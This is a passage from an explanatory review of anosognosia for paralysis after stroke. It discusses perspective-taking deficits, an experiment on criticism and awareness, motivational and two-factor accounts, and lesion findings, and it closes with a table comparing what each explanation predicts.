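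The patients who were most unaware had the most trouble working out what other people thought, but not how a scene looked from another position. The damage associated with poorer scores included frontal areas that help people hold back a response and areas around the back of the temporal lobe that matter for mindreading. However, these are correlations in a small group, and a large stroke could damage awareness and mindreading separately.

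The account explains why a patient fails to correct her mistake, but not how she came to make it. A person with a working arm could be stuck in her own viewpoint and still be right about the arm. The account therefore also needs a source of error, such as a predicted movement.

It also makes an awkward prediction about the physiotherapist question. To answer it, the patient must take another person's viewpoint, which she is bad at, so she should benefit only if her main problem is that she does not think of doing so. The question helped modestly, which fits a patient who can partly make the switch when prompted. A film of herself should help more, because she would see the outside view without having to imagine it. No experiment has compared the two in the same patients.

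### Criticism and awareness

Babinski observed that some of his patients had feared paralysis for years, then seemed not to notice when they became paralysed. In the 1950s, Weinstein and Kahn developed the idea that denial protects patients from distress. This would be a simple explanation for a third-person advantage, because admitting that a stranger is paralysed causes the patient no distress.

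Besharati and colleagues tested whether emotion changes awareness. Eight unaware and eight aware patients took part in the main experiment, and the totals of 11 and 10 include patients from the control experiments. Patients first completed sentences with the obvious missing word while the experimenter praised them. Half an hour later they had to complete sentences with a word that made no sense, which is much harder, and the experimenter criticised them. Before and after each part they answered seven questions about their movement, such as whether they could tie a knot, and then tried some of the actions. A score of 7 meant complete unawareness.

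As intended, patients rated their mood lower after the criticism (2.17 out of 5) than after the praise (3.83). The unaware patients' scores improved by 2.55 points after criticism, compared with 0.75 for the aware patients, and praise did not help. Before the criticism, one woman insisted that she had clapped her hands. Afterwards she said, "I don't think I can move this arm now, it feels weak." Two more unaware patients, who received the criticism first, improved by 5 and 3.5 points. But when the researchers retested the main group one to three days later, the unaware patients were no more aware than before the experiment.

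A simple theory of protective denial does not clearly predict this result. If patients deny paralysis to avoid distress, making them feel worse could just as well strengthen the denial, as Besharati and colleagues point out. Motivation also does not easily explain why a patient would deny her paralysis but admit to other serious problems, or why denial is more common after damage to the right half of the brain. This left-right difference also appears when doctors use a drug to put one hemisphere to sleep before epilepsy surgery.

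The experiment does not isolate the effect of emotion either. Criticism always came with the task that required patients to suppress an obvious word, so practice at suppressing a first response might have helped them set aside their first answer about the arm. Reversing the order does not remove this problem. Criticism also gives a patient evidence about herself. If she learns that she is worse at the sentence task than she thought, she has some reason to doubt her other opinions of herself, whatever her mood. A sad film about strangers would lower her mood without giving her that reason.

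Besharati and colleagues favour a mixed explanation, in which damage to the insula and to structures deep in the brain weakens both signals from the body and the motivation to respond to them. As a result, they propose, news about the paralysis does not seem to matter personally. Patients with damage in those areas improved less after criticism. On this view, the patient keeps her old beliefs because the new evidence affects her too little, not because she wishes to deceive herself.

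*Theoretical, Clinical, and Rehabilitative Aspects of Anosognosia* is more sympathetic to the motivational approach. The editorial describes a man who became aware of his paralysis through video feedback, was extremely distressed, and later tried to avoid the treatment. His distress shows that awareness can be painful, which is a good reason for clinicians to be careful, but it doesn't show that he had been unaware in order to avoid the pain.

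### Why does she not give the belief up?

A person can have a false impression without believing it. Amputees who vividly feel that they are moving a missing hand draw oval lines, just as the unaware stroke patients did, yet they know that the hand is gone. Martin Davies and colleagues therefore look for two factors in anosognosia, as other researchers do for delusions: one that explains where the false idea comes from, and one that explains why the patient does not reject it. The first may differ between patients and could be a predicted movement, loss of feeling or poor attention to the left. The second would be damage to the ability to evaluate beliefs.

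*Assessment of anosognosia for motor impairments* (Aimola Davies, White and Davies, 2010) distinguishes failing to experience paralysis from failing to believe one is paralysed, and argues that either can occur without the other. A patient with no feeling in her arm might not notice that it fails to move, but work out from other evidence that it is paralysed. Another might feel the arm fail to move every time but not retain the information. The paper also reviews an older study by Willanger and colleagues of 55 patients with right-hemisphere strokes. Twenty-five did not report their paralysis consistently when asked. Eleven of them admitted it after a demonstration, though usually not for long, and the other fourteen still denied it after at least three demonstrations. Levine's theory that patients only have to discover their paralysis does not easily explain either group.

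The two-factor account can explain a third-person advantage even if a patient evaluates beliefs about herself and others in the same way. Her impaired evaluation would affect both kinds of belief, but she forms a false idea only about her own arm. When she sees a stranger's arm lying still, she forms the correct belief, so she has nothing to reject. Of all the explanations, this one fits best with a single faculty that treats its owner like anyone else, although it covers only people with brain damage.

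Researchers could test whether the second factor is general by misleading a patient about somebody else. They might show her a film of a man with a paralysed arm, shot from an angle at which the arm seems to move, and then show her the same scene from the front. If she kept her first belief about him as long as she keeps the one about her own arm, the fault would be general. If she gave it up at once, something about herself would be making the belief about her own arm hard to reject. Her lifelong confidence in her arm could also make that belief hard to reject, so the man should be someone she has known for years.

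The rubber-hand experiment provides some evidence against a general fault, because unaware patients readily accepted that the hand had not moved when they had expected someone else to move it. But giving up a momentary expectation is easier than giving up a settled belief about one's own body. The two women who told the Ramachandrans that another person's motionless arm was moving pose a different problem, because nothing obvious gave them a false idea about him.

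Nobody has settled what the second factor is. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou suggest trouble in telling imagined events from real ones, and mention a study in which unaware patients tended to attribute information to an outside source. Someone with this difficulty could mistake a movement she had only planned for one she had seen. Lesion research broadly supports the idea that several faults combine. In 174 patients with right-hemisphere strokes, Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, identified three brain systems whose damage or disconnection contributes to unawareness, including a circuit for planning movement and the limbic system, which is important for emotion. This makes it unlikely that either motor prediction or emotion is the whole explanation.

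### What each explanation predicts

Three kinds of experiment could help distinguish between the explanations. A researcher can tell a person that her own words, work or movement belong to somebody else, show her what an observer saw, or ask her to answer as somebody else would. Most of the predictions in the table are inferences from the explanations, not statements by the researchers who proposed those explanations.

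| Explanation | If she thinks it is someone else's | If she sees an observer's evidence | If she answers from another's viewpoint | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carruthers' two rules | She checks her reading of her own words more carefully | Helps only if it makes her doubt her first reading | Helps, because she has to consider other readings | No direct test on attitudes |
| Motor prediction | She notices that the hand is still | A later replay helps more than a live view | No change | Four unaware patients noticed the still hand when they expected someone else to move it; the physiotherapist question helped, against the prediction |
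| Outdated self-knowledge | She judges her own recent lapses correctly | Helps until the information fades | No change if she consults the same store | Patients with Alzheimer's disease lowered their estimates after a test; Bertrand and colleagues found no study that showed them films of themselves |
| Staying in one's own viewpoint | Helps, because she need not see herself from outside | Helps, because the film shows the outside view | Helps as far as she can make the switch | Unawareness fell from 59 to 46 out of 100 |
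| Motivation | Helps, because she has nothing to lose | She resists it or finds it distressing | Helps if she can report an opinion without accepting it | Criticism reduced unawareness by 2.55 points out of 7, but the effect had gone within one to three days |
| Two factors | Helps only if it removes the false impression | Helps briefly or not at all | Little change | After demonstrations, 11 patients admitted the paralysis, usually briefly, and 14 still denied it |
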